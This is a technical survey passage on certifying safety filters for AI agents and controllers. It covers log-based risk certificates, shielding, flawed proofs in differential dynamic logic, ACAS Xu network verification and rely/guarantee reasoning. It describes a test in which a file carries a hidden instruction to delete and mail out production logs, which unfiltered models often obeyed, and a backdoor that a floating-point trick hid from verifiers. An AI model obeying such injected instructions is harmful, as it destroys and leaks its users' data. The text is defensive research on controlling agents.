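The environment is then a finite controlled Markov chain, or Markov decision process (MDP). Each state-action pair (s, a) has a probability distribution over the next state, which Baheri and Wei call a row. With 16 states and six actions, there are 96 rows. The filter is a list of permitted actions for each state, which always includes HALT. The AI may base its choice on the whole transcript and may choose at random, as long as the action it executes is on the list. The certificate bounds the probability that a run enters an unsafe state within T calls.

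It depends on four assumptions:

- **The facts are sufficient (the Markov assumption).** Given the current state and action, nothing else in the transcript changes the probabilities of the next state. A server that locks an account after five failed logins violates this if no fact records the failures.
- **Harm is permanent.** Once a run has entered an unsafe state, it stays there, so a later repair does not count.
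- **Stopping is safe.** HALT works from every state that is not already unsafe. This would be false for an agent steering a car at speed.
- **The environment ignores who is asking (controller-independence).** The probabilities depend on the state and the action, whichever AI chose the action.

Controller-independence is plausible for a file system, which deletes a file whoever issues the command, but less plausible on the web. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) presents a classifier that tells seven AI browsing agents from humans and from one another by how they type, scroll and move the mouse. A website could use such differences to treat each agent differently, and logs from one agent would then be a poor guide to another's risk.

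The engineers must also list every state that could follow each call. They don't need to know the probabilities, which come from the logs.

### The confidence radius

Suppose the logs contain n observations of one row. Let P̂ be the observed frequencies of its outcomes and P the true probabilities. The distance ‖P̂ − P‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between them over all outcomes. If the row has k possible outcomes, a standard inequality limits the chance of a large distance:

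Pr(‖P̂ − P‖₁ ≥ β) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) · exp(−nβ²/2)

Baheri and Wei accept a total chance of error δ, and divide it equally among the R rows. Setting the right-hand side to δ/R and solving for β gives the confidence radius:

β = √[ (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / δ ) ]

With 4,000 observations per row, 2 outcomes, 96 rows and a 5% chance of error, (2² − 2) × 96 / 0.05 = 3,840, and the radius is β = √(0.0005 × ln 3,840) ≈ √(0.0005 × 8.25) ≈ 0.064. Because the two probabilities in a row sum to 1, both differ from their observed frequencies by the same amount, which is at most half the radius, or 3.2 percentage points.

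The inequality needs a sample size that does not depend on the results. In an agent's logs, earlier results influence which calls the agent makes next and how often. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the sample size n before looking at the logs and use exactly the first n observations of each row.

### The worst AI and the worst probabilities

Let V_k(s) be the bound on the probability of harm within k more calls, starting from state s. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state, V₀ is 0 and the later values follow from

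V_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

The sum runs over the next states s′. C(s, a) is the set of distributions over the listed outcomes that lie within the radius of the observed frequencies. The outer maximum selects the most dangerous permitted call. The inner maximum shifts as much probability as the radius allows from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous.

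Suppose a call has two listed outcomes, harm and no change, and all 4,000 logged calls were harmless. The inner maximum still gives harm a probability of 0.032. If an AI makes this call ten times, the bound on the probability of at least one harm is 1 − 0.968¹⁰, or about 0.28. If the limit for the task is 0.05, the filter has to forbid the call. By the same formula, the filter could permit it only after about 158,000 harmless logged calls.

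With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound computed from the logs holds for every controller the filter admits. The proof is by induction on the number of calls, k. Suppose the confidence sets contain the true probabilities and the bound is correct for k − 1 calls. The AI's next call must be a permitted one, and the true probabilities for that call are among the distributions q, so the true risk over k calls cannot exceed the double maximum. This holds even if the AI remembers its whole history, because by the Markov assumption the next state depends only on the current state and the call.

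The theorem involves two probabilities. The 5% in the radius is the chance that the logs were unrepresentative enough to make the certificate wrong. The certificate is a bound on the chance of harm in one task, assuming the logs were representative enough. Baheri and Wei conclude that the certificate "belongs to the interface, not the model", so a new AI can replace the old one without recalculating the bound.

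To choose a filter, their program starts by permitting everything and forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound meets the limit. It gives priority to forbidding calls that the task seldom needs. They don't claim to find the most permissive safe filter, and Heck and colleagues prove that in general there isn't one. In their example, the agent moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and an action that certainly causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is 0.5. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one of the states is within the limit, while an agent that takes it in both always causes harm. Each run reaches only one of the two states, so a filter cannot tell these agents apart. To be safe, it has to forbid the harmful action in at least one state, which interferes with an agent that takes the harmful action only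 there and was within the limit.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by requiring the agent to divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states before each step. This division shows the filter where the agent plans to take risks. The filter also works with sets of probabilities learned from samples, and it admits every policy that is safe for the whole set. A language model that only proposes tool calls does not provide this division of risk.

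### An omitted outcome and a missing observation

Suppose an agent could call "delete" in a state where nobody has tried it, and the call would always destroy the production database. The engineers list three outcomes: file removed, error, and database destroyed. Because the row for this call has too few observations, Baheri and Wei let C contain every distribution over the three outcomes. The worst of these gives destruction a probability of 1, so the bound for the call is 1 and the filter forbids it. The missing data makes the filter stricter than it might have been, but the certificate is still valid.

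If the engineers forgot the third outcome, destruction, then C contains every distribution over "file removed" and "error", all of which assign destruction a probability of 0. If both listed outcomes are harmless, the bound for the call is 0, although the true probability of harm is 1. Further logs would help only if one of them recorded the omitted outcome.

Existing techniques often assume that the set of possible next states is known in advance, according to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026). Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, classify an omitted failure mode as a fault in the specification, because it has no known probability to add to a bound. A complete list of outcomes is realistic for a narrow call such as reading a file, but for a general shell command it runs into the same difficulty as the exact proofs.

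### Tests against known risks

Baheri and Wei first tested the certificate on a 7 × 7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. The central nine cells are unsafe, a move slips with probability 0.16, and a task lasts 16 moves. With no filter, the worst controller almost always reaches the unsafe block. They built a filter from 12,000 logged episodes, with a limit of 0.10. The certificate's bound on the risk was 0.072, and the exact worst-case risk was 0.009. An adversary that always made the most dangerous permitted move reached the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes.

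The true risk was below the certified bound for all 100 fresh sets of logs drawn at each of two sizes. The bound is conservative, at about eight times the true risk. The filter forbade half of all moves, but it would have forbidden a quarter if the method could have used the observations it discards.

In the file-system test, the agent's task is to make an authorised change in production after getting confirmation. It causes harm if it gives itself write permission in production before confirmation and then writes or deletes, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends a message. Neither hazard appeared in the 4,000 logged episodes, which came from a competent scripted agent.

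A filter that treated the observed frequencies as exact gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk, forbade nothing, and let an adversary cause harm in every trial. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise found that filters built on single estimates can violate their safety limits. Baheri and Wei's filter forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs, and the adversary caused no harm. A simpler rule, forbidding any pair with fewer than ten observations, was also safe but forbade 80.2% of the pairs.

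The certificate in this test was 0.00. With a radius of about 0.064, a bound that small means the permitted calls have hardly any listed route to harm. The hazards were missing from the logs but were on the engineers' list, which provided most of the protection.

### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei then put live language models behind the same filter, without refitting it. They used three small open Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two randomness settings, plus the scripted agent. Each of the seven controllers ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the filter blocked it and prompted the model again. The filter halted the task after blocking four calls in a row.

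| Controller (lowest randomness) | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Success, no filter | Success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the average rate of harm is therefore below 0.29%, and each controller's rate is below 2%. The largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes when the filter was off. When the filter was on, it blocked the 39 injected deletions and nothing else.

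The filter made the mid-sized model much more successful. That model tended to take write permission before asking for confirmation. When the filter refused, the model asked for confirmation and could then finish the task. The smallest model kept proposing the forbidden call until the filter halted it.

Nobody could have predicted these success rates from the unfiltered logs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves this with two systems whose unfiltered runs are statistically identical. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes another violation. Baheri and Wei's safety bound avoids this problem because it covers every reaction the AI could have. It requires only that the environment respond as it did in the logs.

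The six language-model controllers were weak by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether a stronger model would find an effect missing from the engineers' list.

### When history matters

Baheri and Wei also calculate what happens if the Markov assumption is slightly wrong. Let η be the largest distance, measured in the same way as the radius, between the next-state probabilities after two histories that lead to the same state and action. If engineers declare η, they add it to every radius, which raises the certificate by at most Tη/2. Otherwise, the true risk may exceed the certificate by that much. With η = 0.01 and T = 10 calls, this is 0.05, the entire risk budget in the file-system test. Yet an η of 0.01 changes the probability of any outcome by at most half a percentage point per call, and with 4,000 observations the radius is six times as large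 as η.

To look for such effects, they tested whether the next state still depended on the previous state once the current state and action were known. They found no dependence in any of the 160 grid rows or 15 file-system rows with enough data. When they removed the fact that records confirmation, the test flagged 4 of 7 rows, so it can catch a badly chosen set of facts, at least when the omission is this serious. The test cannot examine rows that the logged agent never visited, and it misses dependence on anything more than one step back. Adding the previous action to the test left no grid row with enough data.

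There is little evidence that agents outside such test beds satisfy the Markov assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a similar check on agents' traces and reports a good fit in seven controlled settings, but it leaves checking raw runs from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call the assumption a primary threat to ProbGuard's results, and note that their statistical bounds don't cover an error in the choice of facts. They also learned each model from 30 traces, although by their own analysis they needed at least 185 for the driving tests and 530 for the household tests.

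### Discarding the link between history and proposal

A certificate that holds for every controller has to cover calls that a particular AI would never make in a given state. Zhong and Zhu show how serious a drawback this can be. In their model, which has no probabilities, the AI proposes a call, the filter selects an intervention based on the proposal, such as executing, delaying or rerouting the call, and then the environment responds. The filter must keep the system safe forever, whatever the environment does within the model.

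An AI's proposals in a given state depend on its history. A modeller can simplify by recording every proposal the AI might make in each state, whatever its history. This looks cautious because it leaves none out.

The smallest example has two safe states, 0 and 1, and a failure state that the system cannot leave. The AI's history is either L or R and never changes. With history L it always proposes action a_L, and with history R it always proposes a_R. Action a_L is harmless in state 0 and causes failure in state 1, while a_R is harmless in state 1 and causes failure in state 0. The filter can only execute the proposed action.

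A system that starts in state 0 with history L stays safe forever, and so does one that starts in state 1 with history R. If the model omits the histories, the AI may propose either action in each state, and one of the two causes failure. No proof can then certify either state as safe, even though the AI and the environment are unchanged.

The general theorem is that the full model certifies every state that the simplified model does, whatever the state's possible history, but the simplified model may certify fewer states or none. The two models certify the same states exactly when, for every certifiable state and every proposal, a single intervention is safe for all the histories that could have led to that proposal in that state. Baheri and Wei's safe stop, HALT, is always such an intervention, so ignoring history can make their filter less useful but cannot make certification impossible.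 This argument does not apply to an aircraft in flight, which has no equivalent of HALT.

In a second theorem, Zhong and Zhu prove that seeing the AI's proposal before intervening never reduces what a filter can guarantee. It restores a guarantee when no single intervention is safe in every situation, but for each proposal there is one that is safe in all the situations compatible with it. For example, suppose the filter must choose which of two servers to write to, only one is live, and writing to the other causes damage. If the filter doesn't know which is live, neither choice is safe in both cases. But if the AI proposes "append" only when server A is live and "replace" only when server B is live, the filter can infer the right server from the proposal.

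Zhong and Zhu also ran proposals from three families of language models through a simulated service with two servers, where the filter could hold a call as well as route it. With full information, the filter completed all 428 runs in which the AI's proposals stayed within the model, and broke no rule. When it could not see which server was live, it held every call and completed no runs. These results confirm the reasoning about missing information but, as Zhong and Zhu acknowledge, do not directly test the effect of discarding history.

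In the two-server example, the guarantee depends on the AI's pattern of proposals. If a new version proposes "append" while server B is live, the filter will send the write to the wrong server. Engineers can certify more by using the link between history and proposal, but they must recheck that link whenever they replace the AI.

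## How a faulty controller can be proved safe

A controller with a valid safety proof can still crash the machine if the model misrepresents how the controller and the environment affect each other. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents two such proofs for an automated car that has to stop before an obstacle. A theorem prover accepted both, although the car's safety controller was faulty.

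Differential dynamic logic is a language for proving properties of machines in which software controls continuous motion. It describes the machine as a hybrid program, built from these parts:

- x := e sets x to the value of e, and x := * sets x to any number.
- ?P lets the run continue if P is true and discards the run otherwise.
- x′ = f(x) & Q changes x according to a differential equation while Q holds.
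- α; β runs α and then β, α ∪ β runs one of the two, and α* repeats α any number of times.

The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every run of α that the program does not discard. Selvaraj and colleagues study claims of the form

init → [(env; aux; ctrl; plant)*] guarantee

In each round, env sets what the surroundings do, aux outputs an action, ctrl may override it, and plant moves the machine for at most T seconds. The AI would be in aux, and ctrl plays the same role as the tank's filter. The proof of such a claim uses an invariant, ζ, as the tank's proof does, and ζ must also imply the guarantee.

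Both errors come from the test ?P. The claim does not cover a run that fails a test, even if the same events would end in a collision on the road.

### An obstacle that moves out of the way

The car is at position x with speed v, the obstacle is at c, and the guarantee is x ≤ c. In each round, env may put the obstacle anywhere that leaves the car room to stop with normal braking b, so c − x ≥ v²/(2b). This restriction looks reasonable because no controller could stop for an obstacle that appears right in front of the car.

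The faulty controller accepts a requested acceleration if one period at full acceleration A would not take the car past the obstacle, that is, if c − x ≥ vT + AT²/2. It doesn't check whether the car could still stop afterwards.

Suppose the car is stationary at 0, the obstacle is 1 metre ahead, T is 1 second, A is 2 m/s² and b is 3 m/s². Full acceleration would take the car exactly 1 metre, so the controller accepts a request for 1.8 m/s². A second later, the car is at 0.9 metres and moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/6 = 0.54 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 metres away.

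A real car would hit the obstacle. In the model, env now sets the obstacle's position again, and its test requires a gap of at least 0.54 metres. The obstacle must therefore move to at least 1.44 metres, and the model discards the run in which it stays at 1 metre. The car never passes the obstacle in any remaining run, so the proof succeeds with x ≤ c as the invariant.

Selvaraj and colleagues call such an environment friendly, and give a condition that rules out reliance on it. The modeller first writes down a relation R(e, e₁) between the environment's current choice e and the next choices e₁ that must always remain possible. For the obstacle, R is c ≤ c₁, meaning that it stays put or moves away. The condition is

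ζ(s, e) ∧ R(e, e₁) → ⟨env⟩(e = e₁)

for all values of the variables, where s is the machine's state and ⟨env⟩ means "env has at least one run after which". Their first theorem is that if this condition holds and the loop preserves ζ, the proof does not depend on the environment avoiding any choice in R.

The proof above fails the condition. With the car at 0.9 metres and the obstacle at 1, the invariant x ≤ c is true, but env cannot leave the obstacle where it is. A stronger invariant, v² ≤ 2b(c − x), requires that the car can always stop in time. This invariant meets the condition, but the faulty controller violates it in the example, so the proof fails.

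The corrected controller adds the later stopping distance, (v + AT)²/(2b), to its check. In the example the total is 1.67 metres, so the controller refuses the request. It can be proved safe with the stronger invariant. With the weaker one, even it fails the condition, so failing the condition may mean only that the invariant is too weak.

Programs that generate controllers from a specification have the same problem. The specification usually requires the guarantee only if the assumptions hold, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making an assumption false.

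### Assumptions that leave the controller nothing to do

In the other faulty proof, the controller is the same, but the model adds the assumption that the component requesting accelerations never requests one that would take the car further than its current braking distance within a period. Since env always leaves at least that distance, the car stays behind the obstacle whatever the controller does. The proof is valid, but the safety controller is meant to handle requests that violate this assumption, and the model excludes them.

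The tank shows the same error in its simplest form. With its filter, one step of the tank is

u := *; ((?(ℓ + u ≤ 100); ℓ := ℓ + u) ∪ ?(ℓ + u > 100))

Every proposal has a branch, which either adds the water or leaves the level alone. Now remove the filter and assume that ℓ + u never exceeds 100:

u := *; ?(ℓ + u ≤ 100); ℓ := ℓ + u

The new level is ℓ + u, which is at most 100 by assumption, so the tank without a filter is "provably safe". If the AI proposes adding 10 litres at a level of 95, the model discards the run, but the real tank fills to 105 litres. Both programs contain the same inequality, but only the tank with a filter has a computer that checks it before opening the valve. The proof for the other tank assumes that the AI will satisfy it.

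To detect this, Selvaraj and colleagues remove ctrl and check whether the rest of the loop still preserves the invariant ζ. If it does, the proof establishes nothing about the controller. The engineer should therefore prove that, without the controller, some run starting from a state that satisfies ζ breaks it. The original tank passes this check because, without the filter, a proposal of 10 litres when the level is 95 breaks the invariant. The tank with the extra assumption fails because it has no such run.

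Their second theorem gives a condition that is easier to trace to a particular component. The condition holds if, from some state that satisfies the invariant, env and aux can make choices that violate it, and the motion that follows does not always restore it. The controller then has something to prevent in at least one run.

### Wrong readings and wrong commands

A model can include every proposal and still be wrong about the hardware. Suppose the tank's gauge reads 2 litres low. At a true level of 95 it shows 93, so the filter allows 7 litres and the level reaches 102. In the model, the level can't rise above 102, but the real tank overflows at 100. The extra 2 litres spill, the gauge shows 98, and the filter allows another 2 litres every minute, which also spill. If engineers know that the gauge is never more than 2 litres low, they can lower the filter's limit to 98 and prove the original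 property again.

Now suppose the gauge is exact, but the valve carries out each command for two minutes and ignores commands that arrive in between. At a level of 94, a proposal of 6 litres passes the check, but the valve delivers 6 litres in each of the two minutes and the level reaches 106. No small margin fixes this, because the excess is as large as the proposal. If the tank were empty, the filter would accept a proposal of 100 litres and the valve would deliver 200. The filter has to compare ℓ + 2u with 100.

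*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in a published case study on highway driving. According to the written specification, the neural network's "brake" action always slows a moving car. In the simulator, the action lowered a target speed by 5, and a separate program moved the actual speed towards the target. At a speed of 10 with a target of 20, "brake" set the target to 15 and the car accelerated, so a proof based on the specification would not have applied to that car. Prebet and colleagues found the mismatch by examining the supplied agents by hand, then trained new networks whose actions matched the specification.

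### The collision-avoidance networks

Engineers can also draw the boundary around the neural network alone, without the machine it controls. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers computed a table of the best advisory for each kind of encounter, but the table needs over 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 MB.

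Each network receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

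*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks by searching for inputs that violate them. Each network contains 300 units that output max(0, x), and each unit is either active or inactive. There are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try, so the solver fixes a unit as active or inactive only when it has to, and rules out most combinations without trying them.

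Six of the ten properties held on every network the researchers tested. For example, none of 42 networks gives "clear of conflict" in a specified range of encounters with an intruder directly ahead. A seventh property held on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on four more. An eighth failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged those failures acceptable. A ninth failed on the only network they tested, which they planned to retrain. The solver reached no answer on the tenth property.

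All of these properties concern a single run of a single network, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the motion together. They made assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They then worked backwards from the near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation left:

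1. Divide the near collisions into 1,267,200 small regions.
2. For each region, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep the states in which a network gives the advisory that leads to the region.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which means that the region is unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

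The search usually found a path to a near collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such paths on the original networks, without the rounding, the near collisions still happened. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

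They also proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, though it checked the separation only once a second. With the original networks, they found a near collision at 964.1 feet per second.

Random testing would probably have missed that case. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which vertical separation was shrinking and found about seven near collisions. The aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any of them.

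These results are consistent with those of Katz and colleagues, because a network can correctly order a turn whenever an intruder is directly ahead and still order a bad series of turns. They also don't show that any aircraft in service is unsafe, because the networks compress an early prototype. But the favourable assumptions rule out sensor noise and slow pilots as explanations, so the fault lies in the advisories. Researchers still use the networks alone as a test problem, as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites the original results as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks.

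### Closed-loop proofs in 2025 and 2026

Many tools verify a network together with the machine it controls by computing, for each time step, a set that contains every state the system could have reached. If no set contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step. The sets are somewhat too large, and the excess tends to accumulate, so a tool may fail to certify a safe system.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) tested such tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, including cars, aircraft and a spacecraft. The required property is true in eight of them. Their own tool certified six of the eight, and the best existing tool certified five. No tool certified the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking. The proofs cover 20 to 50 time steps and use a step-by-step approximation of the continuous motion.

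A proof that covers only 50 steps does not show that a car stays safe after that. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, remove the time limit by splitting the proof in two. They first prove in differential dynamic logic that a certain range of actions keeps the machine safe forever. A network verifier then checks that the network chooses an action in this range in every state that satisfies the invariant. For networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advisories, they proved some scenarios safe without a time limit and found counterexamples in others.

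Prebet and colleagues applied this method to their highway networks, and neither passed. The first crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated runs when the car in front braked hard, and in none when a monitor derived from the proof could override it. The second, which they trained on more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 regions of unsafe inputs. Simulations that started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked hard.

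The theorem rules out a crash when the car makes an emergency stop, but a few of these runs still ended that way. The simulator was at fault because it moved the cars in coarse time steps, and the crashes disappeared with finer ones. A disagreement between model and simulator therefore does not by itself show which is wrong.

The second highway network had only two layers of 16 neurons. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report severe difficulties with scale and specification in applying formal verification directly to large models such as language models. They recommend proving properties of the components and interfaces around the model instead.

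### Exact arithmetic and real computers

Even a proof about the network alone may not apply to the program that runs it. Verifiers usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round the result of each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer that uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and works from left to right gets 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1.

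In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used floating-point errors to find counterexamples to a verifier's results. They tested image classifiers with a verifier that certifies an image if no small change to it can alter its classification. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then used the verifier to find the altered image closest to a change of class. They made tiny random changes to that altered image and ran the classifier on the results. They tried 64 images on each of five common implementations of the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the classifier got wrong, although the verifier had certified that no such image existed.

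An ordinary image is unlikely to lie so close to the limit, so the danger comes mainly from attackers. An attacker who supplies the network itself can do much more. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid sums like the one above in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. All eight verifiers they tested missed this backdoor.

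Jia and Rinard reject using a margin to allow for rounding error, for instance by certifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has proved that the error stays within the margin. The tank's 2-litre margin works only because the engineers know how wrong the gauge can be. A sounder remedy is to fix the precision and order of the operations on the deployed computer and verify that exact calculation. Bak and Tran's method runs the networks instead of reasoning about them, so it largely avoids the problem if the aircraft's computer rounds in the same way.

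### Tests for over-strict assumptions

Several tests can reveal that a proof succeeded because the assumptions removed the difficult runs.

| Test | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Find one run that meets the guarantee | Contradictory assumptions that discard every run | A controller with nothing to do, since its model has many safe runs |
| Require a step for every action in every state, as Moon and Varshney do | The tank with no filter | The obstacle that moves away, since every acceleration still has a step |
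| Remove the controller and retry the proof | A controller that the proof doesn't need | A faulty controller that the proof does need |
| Require the environment to keep every choice in R | An environment that rescues the controller | Any behaviour that the modeller left out of R |

The car with the moving obstacle passes the removal test. At 6 m/s it needs 6 metres to stop, so env may put the obstacle exactly 6 metres ahead. Without the controller, the car could accelerate at 2 m/s² and travel 7 metres in the next second. The controller brakes in this situation, so the proof depends on it, but the controller still makes its mistake when the car starts from rest. A single run in which the controller matters is also weak evidence about the other runs, because an assumption may have excluded the harder ones.

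The relation R has a similar limit. For the obstacle, it covers only staying put and moving away. A pedestrian stepping into the gap between the car and the obstacle counts as a move towards the car, so the condition does not require env to allow it.

These tests also take the guarantee as given, so they cannot detect a property that constrains nothing, like the empty list of tool calls in one of the PocketFlow proofs. They examine only the model, so the tank with a gauge that reads 2 litres low passes all four, because its model is consistent and its filter is needed. Somebody has to measure the water in the tank to find the gauge error.

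## Agents and channels missing from the model

The tank can overflow even if its gauge and valve are accurate and the filter's code is correct, because a caretaker might top it up with a hose. The caretaker is an unmodelled agent, meaning a person, program or AI that can change the relevant state but is not in the model.

An unmodelled agent is a different problem from a faulty controller. The filter makes a mistake when it relies on a gauge that reads low, but in the caretaker example it makes the right decision on correct information every minute. An unmodelled agent also differs from a bounded disturbance, such as rain that adds at most 1 litre a minute. Engineers can write that limit into the declared boundary and prove the tank safe against every pattern of rain within it. They can declare a person in the same way if something, such as the width of the hose, really limits how fast the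 person can add water. The proof then holds even if the person is trying to cause a flood, because it already assumes the worst pattern within the limit. If the caretaker is undeclared, the proof assumes that the caretaker adds no water.

### What a program relies on

Programmers face the same problem when several programs share memory. A program that stores a value and reads it back later gets the same value only if no other program has changed it. *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) added two conditions to a program's specification to deal with this. The rely-condition describes the changes the program can expect from others, and the guarantee-condition limits the changes the program itself may make. Both are relations between an earlier state σ and a later state σ′. If the other programs break the rely-condition, the specification no longer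 constrains what the program does.

In Jones's main example, several tasks search an array for the first entry with some property. A shared variable t holds the lowest position found so far. Each task guarantees that it will change t only by lowering it to a position whose entry has the property, and relies on the array staying the same and t never rising. Suppose the task responsible for position 7 reads t = 4 and skips its entry because a lower position has already been found. If another program then raised t to 9, the search could return 9 even though entry 7 qualified and the task that skipped it followed its instructions exactly.

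Before anyone writes the tasks, Jones requires a proof that they can coexist. Each task's guarantee has to imply every other task's rely-condition:

guarᵢ(σ, σ′) ⇒ relyⱼ(σ, σ′), for i ≠ j

The invariant I also has to survive whatever the surroundings are allowed to do:

I(σ) ∧ rely(σ, σ′) ⇒ I(σ′)

(Jones's invariants also refer to the starting state, which the tank's does not need to.)

Jones reads a missing rely-condition as σ′ = σ, meaning that nothing else changes the state. If the guarantee-condition is missing, the program may make any change it has access to. Two programs that can write to the same memory, but were written without sharing in mind, therefore fail the coexistence test because each specification assumes the other program will leave the memory unchanged and neither guarantees it.

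### A second inlet

The tank's proof has no rely-condition, so it assumes that only the AI's valve changes the level. A second inlet that delivers up to 5 litres a minute would break that assumption. Suppose the level is 94 and the AI proposes adding 6 litres. The filter computes 100 and opens the valve, but the second inlet adds another 5 litres and the level reaches 105.

The step about the surroundings fails because ℓ ≤ 100 and ℓ′ ≤ ℓ + 5 do not imply ℓ′ ≤ 100. This breaks both cases of the original induction. The new level can reach ℓ + u + 5 when the filter executes a proposal, and ℓ + 5 when it blocks one.

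Declaring the inlet and lowering the filter's limit to 95, as with the gauge that reads 2 litres low, fixes the first case, because ℓ + u + 5 is then at most 100. It doesn't fix the second, because once the tank is at 100, the filter blocks every proposal and the level still reaches 105 a minute later with the AI's valve shut. An even lower limit only delays the overflow. If the limit were 50 litres, the inlet would fill the rest of the tank in ten minutes, and the tank would then overflow.

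Jones's method was written for programs, but it has a rule that exposes this mistake. A rely-condition must be transitive, so two permitted changes in a row must together be a permitted change, because others may act many times while a program waits. "The water level rises by at most 5" is not transitive, since two such rises can add up to 10. If c is a clock reading in minutes, the condition ℓ′ − ℓ ≤ 5(c′ − c) is transitive, and it makes clear that the total rise has no limit.

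A better filter could not prevent an overflow, because any filter can only allow or block water through the valve, and with the valve shut the second inlet can overflow even an empty tank within 21 minutes. Baheri and Wei's certificates assume a safe stop, called HALT. For the tank, HALT was a closed valve, which the second inlet makes unsafe.

A drain that removes at least 5 litres a minute whenever there is water in the tank does help. If the inlet runs steadily, the drain cancels it. The level then rises by at most u when the filter executes a proposal and not at all when it blocks one, so the original limit of 100 is enough.

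If the inlet instead delivers its 5 litres in one burst at the start of each minute, the drain cannot remove them at once, so the tank needs both a margin to absorb each burst and the drain to keep bursts from accumulating. With a limit of 95 litres and a starting level no higher than that, the level peaks at no more than 100 and returns to 95 or less by the end of the minute.

For every state that satisfies the invariant, the controller must therefore have an action that preserves it under every disturbance within the declared limits. Declaring a disturbance adds cases to the proof but gives the controller no new actions. The drain does give it a new action, but the proof must then assume that the drain has power, a clear outlet and somewhere other than the yard to send the water, and that nobody closes it. If the AI can close the drain, the proof must cover that too.

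### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A model can include every relevant agent and still miss what one of them does to another. A road accident shows this, though it involved no formal proof. The details come from an investigation that the driverless taxi operator Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

A Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A pedestrian crossing against the signal had passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan struck her and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later.

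The car's software was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian and checking whether their predicted paths would conflict with its own. According to Exponent, it did not consider that the two might collide with each other. In Jones's terms, the planner relied on each road user continuing along its own path, and the Nissan broke that condition by hitting the pedestrian.

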